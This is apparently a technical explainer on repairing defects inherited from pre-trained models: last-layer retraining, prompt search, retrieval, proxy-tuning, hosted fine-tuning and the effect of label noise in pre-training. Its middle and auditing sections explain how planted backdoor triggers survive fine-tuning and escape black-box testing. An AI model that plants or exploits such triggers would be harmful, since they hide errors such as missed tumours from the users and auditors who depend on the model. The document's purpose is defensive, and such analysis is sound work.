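Suppose each tile has just two features. One is c, the network's noisy estimate of whether the tissue is tumour, and the other is s, the staining style, which is +1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B. The label y is +1 for tumour and −1 for normal. Let c equal y plus noise with variance 1, and let s agree with y in 95% of the training tiles, which makes their correlation ρ = 0.9. The head w_c·c + w_s·s with the smallest average squared error then has

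w_c = (1 − ρ²)/(2 − ρ²) = 0.16 and w_s = ρ/(2 − ρ²) = 0.76.

A typical tumour tile from hospital B scores 0.16 − 0.76 = −0.60, so the head classifies it as normal. Retraining the head on tiles where tumours come equally often from both hospitals leaves the features unchanged, but the correlation ρ is now 0 and the weights become 0.5 and 0. The same tile then scores 0.5.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that this works on real networks. Their main example was Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the type of bird. A ResNet-50 trained on these images was only 73.8% accurate on the worst group, the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced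 the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%. Even a network trained only on matching backgrounds scored 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on the normal test images. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

The repair, called deep feature reweighting, discards the head and trains a new one on held-out data with the same number of examples from each group. The experiments used a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, and averaged the heads trained on ten random balanced subsets.

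| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA: hair colour | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments: toxicity | Mention of an identity | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

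The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the misleading cue is usually right. The best competing method, which retrains the whole network and needs group labels for every training example, scored 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the four worst groups. The new heads came close to these scores or beat them, and needed group labels only for a small validation set.

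Kirichenko and colleagues also found where the method stops working. They built images with a handwritten digit on top and a harder object below. In training, the digit predicted the label perfectly, and the trained networks scored 0% when the two halves disagreed. A new head trained on the networks' features could still classify the lower half when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a photograph of a car or truck. The networks seem to have learned too little about the cars and trucks for a new head to tell them apart.

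Their test on ImageNet shows a similar limit. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape in only 21.4% of images where shape and texture conflicted. Retraining its head on images with the original texture removed raised this to 34.0%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.0% to 65.1%. When the whole network was trained from scratch on the altered images, it classified by shape in 81.4% of the conflicting images. Retraining let the head make more use of the shape features the network already had, but most of the possible improvement required different features.

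### Why the correction is often incomplete

Some researchers had reported that a new head helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, which would have removed the need for better-balanced data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the retraining, and found that the new head brought significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original data. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that training a head on unseen data pushes it towards a more robust solution.

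The apparent exceptions balanced the groups indirectly. One method gives more weight to the examples the original model gets wrong, most of which belong to minority groups. A laboratory that retrains the last layer on its own skewed data should therefore expect little improvement, unless it knows which groups to balance or has a reasonable proxy for them.

The geometry of the features matters as well. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that the usual penalty on large weights favours features that vary a lot. Let λₖ be the variance of the features along direction k, and let vₖ measure how much that direction contributes to the spread of the head's scores. The penalty is then proportional to

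Σ vₖ²/λₖ.

If staining style has variance 25 and the tumour signal has variance 1, using the tumour signal incurs 25 times the penalty that staining style does for the same effect on the score. Whitening removes this imbalance by transforming the features so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated.

Whitening needs no group labels, and the user does not have to know about the bias. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that this is because negation words may not be a high-variance feature and may sometimes be needed for the right answer. Whitening assumes that the most prominent features are the misleading ones, which seems reasonable for Phikon-v2 but would be a bad assumption for a model whose strongest direction represents the diagnosis.

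Retraining the last layer is also less effective when features respond to both the right cue and the wrong one. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin and none of the malignant ones did, so they pasted patches onto some malignant images to balance the data. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%.

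When Le and colleagues examined which parts of an image activated individual features, they found that the new head had dropped features that responded only to patches. But it kept some that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch instead when there was one. The accuracies also suggest that the new head still used patches, since it correctly classified 98.6% of malignant images with a pasted patch and 85.8% of those without. The balanced set had only 240 images, though, and a larger one might have given a better head.

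A linear head can sometimes separate signals that are mixed together in the features. If one feature is c + s and another is c − s, adding them cancels s. The head fails when all the features mix c and s in roughly the same proportion, or when it has too few examples to learn the right combination.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, traced much of the mixing in one common type of image network to an averaging step before the head. For each feature, such a network has a grid of values, one per region of the image, and it averages each grid into one number. They trained networks on images that joined a digit to a photograph, with the photograph deciding the label. A single grid often responded to both the digit and the photograph, but in different places, and averaging discarded the information about location.

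To measure the effect on predictions, they replaced the photograph or the digit with one from another image and recorded how much the output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total effect in the original network and 81.6% after they retrained the head. When they replaced the plain average with a small trained module that chooses which regions to count, the share rose to 95.2%, almost the same as in a network whose training data had no misleading digit (95.6%). Accuracy improved less. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst-performing groups rose from 67.4% to 73.3% with a new head and to 74.6% with the module. The module brought no real gain when the misleading cue was the digit's colour, because both cues were in the same place. It also requires the grids, which a provider that returns only a feature vector does not supply.

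Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, offer a way to separate what a head can repair from what it cannot. Take a network trained on skewed data and compare its error on clean tests with that of a network trained on clean data. The extra error is the sum of two differences:

The error of the skewed network minus the error of the clean network equals

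(error of the skewed network − error with a clean-trained head on the skewed body)
+ (error with a clean-trained head on the skewed body − error of the clean network).

A new head can remove the first difference. The second arises because the body has lost useful features or never learned them. Tsoy and Konstantinov extended this calculation to every block of layers in four types of image network and found that no single block accounted for the whole shortcut. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the misleading feature, and deeper layers mostly by forgetting the useful ones. Kirichenko and colleagues' conclusion that the fault lies in the weights on the features, not the features themselves, fits Waterbirds well but is too strong as a general rule, as their own results on texture suggest.

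### Defects that the user's data never trigger

All these repairs used data that exposed the problem, but the user's data normally contain no example of a planted trigger. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) use a linear model to explain why such a defect can survive further training.

Describe a tile by two numbers. The first, x₁, is +1 for tumour tissue and −1 for normal tissue. The second, x₂, is 1 if the tile has a green square and 0 if it does not. The laboratory inherits a classifier with weights w = (0.5, −3), which calls a tile tumour if w·x is positive. It then trains on its own tiles, which have no squares, with targets of +1 for (1, 0) and −1 for (−1, 0). The gradient of half the squared error is

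(w·x − y)x.

This is a multiple of x, and the second entry of x is always 0, so the second weight stays at −3. With a step size of 0.5, the first weight goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and approaches 1. The finished classifier classifies every tile in the laboratory's collection correctly. But a tumour tile with a green square scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the classifier labels it normal.

With more dimensions, the final weights are the inherited weights plus a weighted sum of the training inputs. The set of all such sums is the span of the inputs, and training leaves the inherited weights unchanged in every direction perpendicular to it. Such directions always exist if the user has fewer examples than the input has dimensions. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would eventually erase the −3, but with a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, 10,000 steps of plain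 gradient descent remove only about 5% of it.

Discarding the old head might seem to solve the problem, since the new one starts without any inherited weights. But the frozen features can respond to the square themselves. Suppose the network supplies a single feature,

z = 0.5x₁ − 3x₂,

and the laboratory trains a new head v, starting from zero, so that the score is vz. To give ordinary tiles the scores +1 and −1, v must rise to 2. Each square then changes the score by 2 × (−3) = −6. The new head has never seen a square, yet it has doubled the response to it.

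The argument also applies if every weight can change. The gradient for the feature's weights is a multiple of x, so the weight on x₂ stays at −3. Training the head and the feature together from the same starting point, in very small steps, gives v ≈ 0.94 and z ≈ 1.06x₁ − 3x₂. A square then lowers the score by about 2.8, which is less than with the frozen feature but still enough to hide a tumour.

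Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, used the same property to explain a weakness of full fine-tuning. It changes the features of inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data more than those of other inputs, so the head no longer suits the other inputs. Across ten pairs of image datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy in-domain and 59% out-of-domain, against 83% and 66% for linear probing. Training the head first and then the whole network beat both methods. The advantage of linear probing depends on good pre-trained features, and with worse features full fine-tuning could do better out-of-domain too.

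In a deep network, the span argument holds exactly only for the first layer, because training changes the inputs to every later layer. The argument is weaker still for image networks such as ResNet-18, whose first layer processes patches of 7 by 7 pixels. Ordinary photographs contain enough different patches to span that small space. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether planted defects survive in such networks.

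Salman and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet after adding a yellow square to some of the dog images, without changing any labels. They then adapted the network to other image collections without squares. Their attack success rate is the share of correctly classified test images that the network gets wrong once they add the square. The square can also cause errors by covering something important, so they compared each result with that of a network pre-trained on clean images.

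When the body was frozen and only a new head was trained, the planted association raised the attack success rate on all the collections Salman and colleagues tested. Full-network tuning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The effect appeared even when only a small share of the pre-training images had the square, and planting more squares did not consistently make it stronger. Salman and colleagues also adapted other network designs to CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The effect again persisted when the body was frozen, but full-network tuning weakened it more than in ResNet-18.

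They also tried to remove the association by adding squares at random to the adaptation images, so that the square predicted nothing. This worked with full-network tuning, but part of the effect remained when the body was frozen.

The one-feature example shows how this can happen. The feature's value z is −3.5 for normal tissue with a square, −2.5 for tumour with a square, −0.5 for plain normal tissue and 0.5 for plain tumour. The classes alternate as z increases, so a linear head, which can only set a threshold on z, gets at least one of the four wrong. If the feature's weights can change, the tiles with squares supply the missing gradient, and training can move the −3 that a square adds to z to zero.

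### Ordinary biases in the frozen features

A yellow square is artificial, so Salman and colleagues repeated the test with biases that occur naturally. From COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, they built a pre-training set in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They then adapted the network to 485 pictures of cats and 485 of dogs, none of which included people. The network was still highly sensitive to the presence of people, whether they froze its body or tuned the whole network.

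The next experiment trained networks to tell young faces from old ones in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. In pre-training, 80% of the young faces were women and 80% of the old faces were men. Salman and colleagues then adapted the network to one of three sets: only women, 80% women, or equal numbers of men and women. Each set had as many young faces as old ones within each gender. In every case, the adapted network was more sensitive to gender than a network pre-trained on balanced faces. This was true even when every layer could change, although that had been enough to remove the effect of the yellow square.

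Finally, Salman and colleagues tested ImageNet without altering it. A network trained on ImageNet tends to predict "chain-link fence" for images with a chain-like pattern and "tennis ball" for images with a yellow circle. CIFAR-10 has no class for either. When they adapted an ImageNet network to CIFAR-10 and laid the chain pattern over all the test images, the predictions shifted heavily towards one of the ten classes. The yellow circle also skewed the predictions. Both effects appeared with a frozen body and with full-network tuning, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were largely unaffected. The likely reason is that the ImageNet features still respond strongly to fences and tennis balls, and the CIFAR-10 images did not train the new head to ignore that response.

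## What can be corrected through an API alone?

An API user can correct many defects if the model can already produce the right answer and the user can either ask for it clearly or recognise it. The weights don't change, so a defect remains for any input that the correction doesn't cover.

Some defects are easy to deal with once the user knows about them, but most need more than a simple change to the input. If the hospital laboratory knew about the green square, it could crop the corners off every tile before sending it, and the trigger would never reach the model.

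### Better prompts

Suppose the laboratory also sends written pathology reports to a language model, which sorts them by urgency. The easiest correction is to add an instruction, such as "treat 'cannot exclude malignancy' as urgent", perhaps with a few worked examples. Finding good wording by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the search.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), one such method, runs the current prompt on a few training tasks and collects the model's reasoning, its answers and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. A language model then uses this material to rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same tasks, the program adds it to a pool and scores it on a larger validation set. It picks the next prompt to revise from those with the best score on at least one validation task, so a prompt that does well on an unusual task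 stays in the search even if its average score is low.

On six tasks, this raised the average score of GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, from 53.0 to 65.2. The largest gain, from 38 to 69, came on questions that need facts from more than one document. The improved prompt included an instruction to look at what the first search had found and then search for what was still missing. GPT-4.1 mini could evidently do this already, but did not do it without the instruction. An earlier prompt-search method averaged 57.1 when it could change only the instructions, and 58.7 when it could also add worked examples.

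Prompt search can do better than training. On Qwen3 8B, a small open model, the prompt-search method GEPA averaged 54.9 with about 3,900 attempts per task, while reinforcement learning with LoRA averaged 48.9 with 24,000. Reinforcement learning scored higher on competition mathematics, 38 to 32.

Some search methods need no labelled answers because a language model acts as the judge and compares the outputs. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that the result then depends on how good the judge is. If the judge has the same upstream bias as the model it is judging, its comparisons won't steer the search away from that bias.

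A fixed prompt also has to serve every input. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small open model to write advice for each input. The large model answers with this advice in its prompt, and the score of its answer is the advisor's reward in reinforcement learning, so the method needs no gradients from the large model. To save money, they trained each advisor with a cheap model and then used it with an expensive one.

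One of their tasks was to calculate a person's tax from a financial profile and the complete filing instructions. GPT-5.2 got 67.2% right alone and 85.6% with an advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini. The test set had only 25 problems, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. An untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's own accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%, but training the advisor raised it to 76.8%.

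In a test where both methods were possible, an advisor achieved most of the improvement that direct training did. Asawa and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B translate Kalamang, a language with very little written material, and scored the output by its similarity to a reference translation. The original model scored 31.2, compared with 39.0 with an advisor and 42.4 after reinforcement learning on its own weights. An advisor did not significantly improve results on school and competition mathematics, where the large model already performed well.

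### What a prompt cannot change

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence about which of the tasks from pre-training the model now faces. They pre-trained small networks on sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with a random bias. After h heads and t tails, the best prediction for the probability of heads is

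(h + 1)/(h + t + 2).

A prompt of one head and seven tails moves the model's predicted probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/10, which is correct for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. With a longer prompt in similar proportions, the prediction stays near 20% and each new flip changes it less.

Now suppose the coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability. The ideal predictor starts at 1/2 and moves quickly towards 0.2 or 0.8 as the flips come in. No prompt produces this behaviour, because more evidence always moves the network's predictions towards a single bias. Fifty heads and fifty tails, for example, would make it predict as if the coin were fair. In the experiments, LoRA and full fine-tuning reached the ideal predictor, but even prefixes made of trained vectors did not.

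These networks were tiny, and a large language model has learned far more tasks than any coin predictor. Genewein and colleagues admit it is hard to say what would count as a new task for such a model.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found a limit in the attention layers themselves. In an attention layer, each position in the text takes a weighted average of information from other positions. Let Aᵢⱼ be the weight that position i gives to position j. If a one-token prefix takes a share a of position i's attention, the weight on every other position becomes

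A'ᵢⱼ = (1 − a)Aᵢⱼ,

and the output at position i changes from tᵢ to

t'ᵢ = (1 − a)tᵢ + av,

where v depends only on the prefix. Suppose a position gives 60% of its attention to "mass" and 30% to "benign". A prefix that takes half the attention leaves 30% and 15%, so "mass" still gets twice as much as "benign". Fine-tuning can change that ratio.

Petrov and colleagues pre-trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but a trained prefix did not, because the model kept attending to the smallest numbers first. They conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills from pre-training but cannot teach a task that needs a new attention pattern.

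The equations are exact only for a layer whose inputs the prefix has not changed, such as the first. Later layers receive different inputs, so their attention can shift. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns in large language models considerably, but the models still performed poorly. The conclusion about skills is therefore better supported than the claim that attention patterns stay fixed.

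Prompting is also limited because there are far fewer short prompts than possible sets of answers. With V possible tokens, there are only V one-token prompts, but there are V^V ways to give each one-token question a one-token answer. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers through text prompts of practical length. They also prove that a prompt much longer than the task can make the model give the same answer to all questions of the same length that end in the same token. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known efficient method is guaranteed to find it. These are worst-case results, and GEPA's scores show that a search can often find a good prompt anyway.

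### Supplying a missing fact

Retrieval is the usual repair when facts were missing from the pre-training data or have since gone out of date. A search program compares the user's question with a collection of documents and puts the closest passages in the prompt. If a pathology laboratory's language model learned a grading scheme that pathologists have since replaced, the laboratory can supply the current one this way. The model can use the new scheme only while it is in the prompt, which depends on the search finding it.

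Agrawal and colleagues tested retrieval on GPT-4o, which had to write programs for a new type of AMD chip. Without retrieval, the programs used an average of 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity. Adding passages from the technical manuals raised this to 16.33%. A GEPA prompt with instructions on how to apply the manuals reached 26.85% with no retrieval at run time, though the search that produced the prompt had access to the manuals. They describe these results as early.

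The tax experiment distinguishes more clearly than the Kalamang test between having a fact and using it. GPT-5.2 had the complete filing instructions in its prompt and still got about a third of the answers wrong. The advisor improved its accuracy without needing any extra rules. In the Kalamang test, GPT-4o mini received translations of similar phrases with each sentence and scored 33.1. A trained advisor raised the score to 45.8, compared with 51.6 for a human expert. This result is harder to interpret because the advisor may have learned some Kalamang vocabulary as well as how to use the phrases.

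Retrieval changes the input x in g(f(x)) but leaves f and g alone. Suppose the model that sorts reports by urgency has learned the rule

score = 2c + 1.5h,

and calls a report urgent if the score is above 1. Here c is 1 if the model can tell that the report meets the medical criterion, and h is 1 if the report mentions a famous cancer centre. A report that meets a new criterion gets c = 0 at first, because the model has never heard of it. Retrieving the guideline makes c = 1, and the score rises from 0 to 2. But a harmless report from the famous centre scores 1.5 both before and after retrieval. The fact is now available, and the bias is unchanged.

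Instructing the model to ignore the hospital's name might reduce this second error. Deleting the name from each report would be more reliable, unless other details also identify the hospital.

### Choosing among several answers

A user can also ask the same question many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt is correct with probability q, independently of the others, then n attempts include at least one correct answer with probability

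1 − (1 − q)^n.

For q = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 63%. For q = 0.0001, it is only 1%, and the user would need about 30,000 attempts to reach 95%.

The formula applies to one question at a time. Suppose a model always answers one question in a hundred correctly and always gets the others wrong. Its average accuracy is 1%, and asking every question 100 times would still solve only 1% of them. An upstream defect can easily cause this kind of consistent error, so repeated sampling may help much less than the average accuracy suggests.

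The user must also recognise the correct answer. Suppose a checker approves every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. With q = 0.01, the share of approved answers that are correct is

0.01/(0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 17%.

A programmer can run tests on each attempt. A laboratory that already had a reliable check for a diagnosis would hardly need the model.

Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *BBox-Adapter*, trained a small model of 0.1 to 0.3 billion parameters to do the checking. It learns to give higher scores to good answers than to the large model's other attempts. The good answers can come from labelled data or from a stronger model's preferences. The large model then proposes several versions of each sentence, the small one scores them, and the program continues from the three best. In principle, this changes the probability of an answer y to a question x from p(y | x) to something proportional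 to

p(y | x) × exp(g(x, y)),

where g is the small model's score. An answer that the large model never produces has p = 0, and no score can change that.

The table compares the share of satisfactory answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo with the scorer against the share after fine-tuning, which Microsoft ran on its own servers.

| Task | Original model | With BBox-Adapter | Hosted fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
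| StrategyQA: implicit reasoning | 66.6% | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 67.5% | 74.3% | 69.9% |
| TruthfulQA: common misconceptions | 77.0% | 83.6% | 95.0% |
| ScienceQA: science questions | 72.9% | 79.4% | 79.0% |

Training the scorer for the mathematics task cost $11.58, compared with $216.50 for fine-tuning. Running it cost $12.46 per thousand questions, compared with $1.22 for the original model and $28.30 for the fine-tuned one. The extra attempts alone do not explain the gains, because StrategyQA results were worse with an untrained scorer than with no scorer.

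Changing the weights can still work better. On StrategyQA, the open model Mixtral scored 59.9% alone, 66.1% with a scorer and 73.8% with a LoRA module of similar size. A scorer trained with GPT-3.5 Turbo also did little for Mixtral in mathematics, raising its score from 47.5% to 47.6%. Mixtral already solved nearly half of these problems, so a shortage of correct attempts probably doesn't explain the small gain. Perhaps the scorer had learned to spot GPT-3.5 Turbo's typical mistakes, and Mixtral makes different ones.

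### Using output probabilities

If the API returns probabilities, the user can adjust them before choosing each token. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, fine-tune a small model and apply the resulting change to a large one. Let s be the large model's scores for all possible next tokens, s⁻ the scores of the small model before tuning and s⁺ its scores afterwards. The new probabilities are

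softmax(s + s⁺ − s⁻).

Equivalently, the program multiplies each of the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the tuned small model's probability to the untuned one's, then rescales the products to sum to one. Suppose the large model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.2 and "routine" 0.8. Tuning raises the small model's probability for "urgent" from 0.3 to 0.75 and lowers its probability for "routine" from 0.7 to 0.25. The products are 0.2 × 0.75/0.3 = 0.5 for "urgent" and 0.8 × 0.25/0.7 = 0.29 for "routine". After rescaling, the probability of "urgent" is 0.64.

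Liu and colleagues used a tuned 7-billion-parameter chat model to steer the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On average, this closed 88% of the gap between the untuned large model and its chat version, but results varied widely between tasks. The share of toxic continuations fell from 67.4% to 0%, the same as in the large chat model. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, only about halfway to the large chat model's 51.8%. In programming, the steered large model usually did no better than the small tuned model alone.

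In mathematics, the method changed tokens more on the left side of an equation, where the model sets up the calculation, than on the right side, where it writes the result. On questions about common misconceptions, the words that rose most in probability came from cautious phrases such as "is a common myth". These results suggest that the method transfers style and ways of reasoning more than facts.

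The method can transfer some knowledge, though. Liu and colleagues further trained a small model on news articles about events more recent than GPT-3.5's training data. They then used it to correct GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice questions about the news, which raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. The articles came from searches for the test questions, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and did not let users continue a partial answer, so the method worked only for answers one token long.

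The large and small models must also use the same list of tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting the models' predictions to bytes, the units in which computers store text. With this method, a steered Llama 3.1 model consistently beat both its untuned version and the small tuned model.

Proxy-tuning can repair an upstream defect only if the user first repairs it in the small model. Suppose a planted phrase adds 6 to the large model's score for "routine". If the phrase does not affect the small model's score, or affects it equally before and after tuning, s⁺ − s⁻ contains nothing to cancel the 6. If the phrase added 6 to the small model's score before tuning and adds nothing afterwards, the difference contains −6, which cancels the phrase's effect on the large model. Removing the effect from the small model would require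 tuning data that include the phrase.

### Fine-tuning on the provider's computers

Some providers let users fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The user uploads inputs with the desired answers, the provider trains the model on them, and the user queries the result through the API. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. It suggests the method for classification, nuanced translation, answers in a fixed format and cases where a model fails to follow instructions. OpenAI checks each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories and blocks it if too many answers fail.

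Hosted fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can get around some limits on prompts. But a trigger that appears in none of the user's examples can survive, as it can when users train the model themselves. Sun and colleagues add that providers often do not disclose which layers they train, and that privacy concerns can make it hard to upload data such as health records.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to the company's *Deprecations* page. On May 7, 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to create training jobs. On July 2, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it too. The remaining customers can create training jobs until January 6, 2027.

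Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. The guide lists only three models for fine-tuning, all versions of GPT-4.1, and OpenAI plans to shut down the smallest, GPT-4.1 nano, and its fine-tuned versions on October 23, 2026. The recommended replacement, GPT-5.4 nano, is not on the guide's list, so customers who move to it must correct it another way. Prompts are easier to move between models. The prompts that GEPA found for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0.

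Other companies still offer hosted training. In early 2026, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, for existing customers, and expected to be the only company offering this from April. Thinking Machines Lab offers Tinker, a service for training open models. According to the company's *LoRA Primer*, Tinker trains LoRA modules, with a default rank of 32, and does not offer full fine-tuning. Because the weights of models such as Qwen are public, a user who lost access to Tinker could repeat the training elsewhere.

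### Checking a model from outside

A user who has made a correction needs to know whether it worked. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the laboratory tests 3,000 reports and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

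This holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the inputs the model will receive. Rewording each of 30 reports a hundred times does not produce 3,000 independent tests. The laboratory also needs fresh reports to test a prompt that it chose using the old ones. Suppose it tries 50 prompts on 60 reports, and each prompt has a true failure rate of 5%. Each prompt has a 4.6% chance of making no errors. If the prompts' results are independent, the chance that at least one looks perfect is about 90%.

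Changing the prompt also makes earlier tests unreliable. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for harmless-looking additions that would make a model fail. They found a prompt containing trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. With this prompt, the model ended most answers by copying a placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of filling it in.

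Researchers who study audits differ on how much queries alone can establish. Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit. The later paper *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes it as the minimum that an informative audit needs. It argues that queries are useful because they test the actual system, work for any type of model and show how the system would behave in practice. The two positions are compatible, because queries provide good evidence about ordinary inputs but weak evidence about inputs the auditor would not think to try.

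Planted triggers are the clearest example. Suppose a phrase that makes the model label any report "routine" appears by chance in one report in ten million. In 3,000 random tests, the laboratory would have a 0.03% chance of meeting it. The low natural rate offers no protection, because an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every report. The laboratory can't find the phrase by trying every possibility either. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-word sequences, and testing them all at a thousand queries per second would take about 4,000 years.

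## What does label noise in pre-training do to an adapted model?

A few wrong labels in pre-training can make an adapted model slightly better on data like the user's own but worse on data unlike it. Both effects are largest when the user trains only a new head, and they shrink as the user trains more of the weights.

Developers who collect data from the web can hardly avoid such errors. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, give the example of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. Training it on two billion uncleaned pairs from the web only matched the result of training it on 400 million pairs that OpenAI had carefully cleaned. They coined the term "noisy model learning" for adapting a model pre-trained on faulty labels without access to those labels. Earlier researchers studying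 noisy labels mostly assumed that whoever trains the model has the faulty data and can correct it.

### A controlled test of wrong labels

The original experiments used one network, ResNet-50, and kept its body frozen. Chen and colleagues later added ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, along with LoRA and full fine-tuning. They added errors to the pre-training data at rates of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% to compare otherwise identical models. In one set of runs, they pre-trained on ImageNet-1K and changed that share of the labels to a random other class. In the other, they used captioned images, 15 million for ResNet-50 and 27 million for ViT-B-16, and swapped captions between images.

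The 0% models learned from the original data, which already contained errors. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels incorrect, and web captions are probably less reliable. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding more errors.

Random errors are also easier to handle than systematic ones. At 30% noise, 70% of pier images still have the label "pier", and each of the 999 wrong classes gets only about 0.03% of them, so "pier" is still by far the best guess. ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.0% to 73.1% for ResNet-50 and from 78.7% to 68.1% for ViT-B-16.

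For the in-domain tests, Chen and colleagues then adapted each model to 14 image collections, including pets, cars, satellite pictures and tiles of lymph-node tissue, the last of which is close to the hospital laboratory's task. For the out-of-domain tests, they trained on photographs or sketches and tested on other styles of picture, such as clip art. They also trained the caption-based models on ImageNet and tested them on six variants of it.

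With a linear head, in-domain accuracy rose when 5% or 10% of the pre-training labels were wrong, then fell as the noise increased further. Out-of-domain accuracy was already lower at 5% noise and kept falling as the noise increased. ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16 both showed this pattern with both kinds of pre-training. Chen and colleagues tried LoRA only on ViT-B-16, where the pattern was the same but the differences between clean and noisy models were smaller. Full fine-tuning reduced the differences further, leaving little in ResNet-50 but a significant gap in ViT-B-16. Because ViT-B-16 is larger and also has a different design, this comparison can't establish whether size or design makes inherited noise harder to remove.

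The in-domain benefit is small. Chen and colleagues also used the ImageNet versions of ResNet-50 as the starting point for four programs that find objects in everyday photographs. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet draw boxes around the objects, and Mask R-CNN and SOLOv2 trace their outlines. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent and each program's average precision from 0 to 100.

| Wrong labels in pre-training | ImageNet accuracy | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | Mask R-CNN | SOLOv2 |
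| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80.0 | 38.5 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 32.2 |
| 5% | 79.2 | 38.6 | 38.4 | 31.4 | 32.7 |
| 10% | 78.6 | 38.6 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 32.4 |
| 20% | 76.3 | 38.4 | 37.9 | 31.2 | 32.0 |
| 30% | 73.1 | 37.9 | 37.0 | 30.3 | 31.4 |

At 5% noise, the four programs gained between 0.1 and 0.5 points. Ordinary variation between training runs could produce differences that small, and the four programs are not independent tests because they all started from the same pre-trained networks. The same pattern appeared in the separately pre-trained ViT-B-16 and caption models, which makes the claim that slight noise helps more convincing, but I would still not advise adding errors on purpose.

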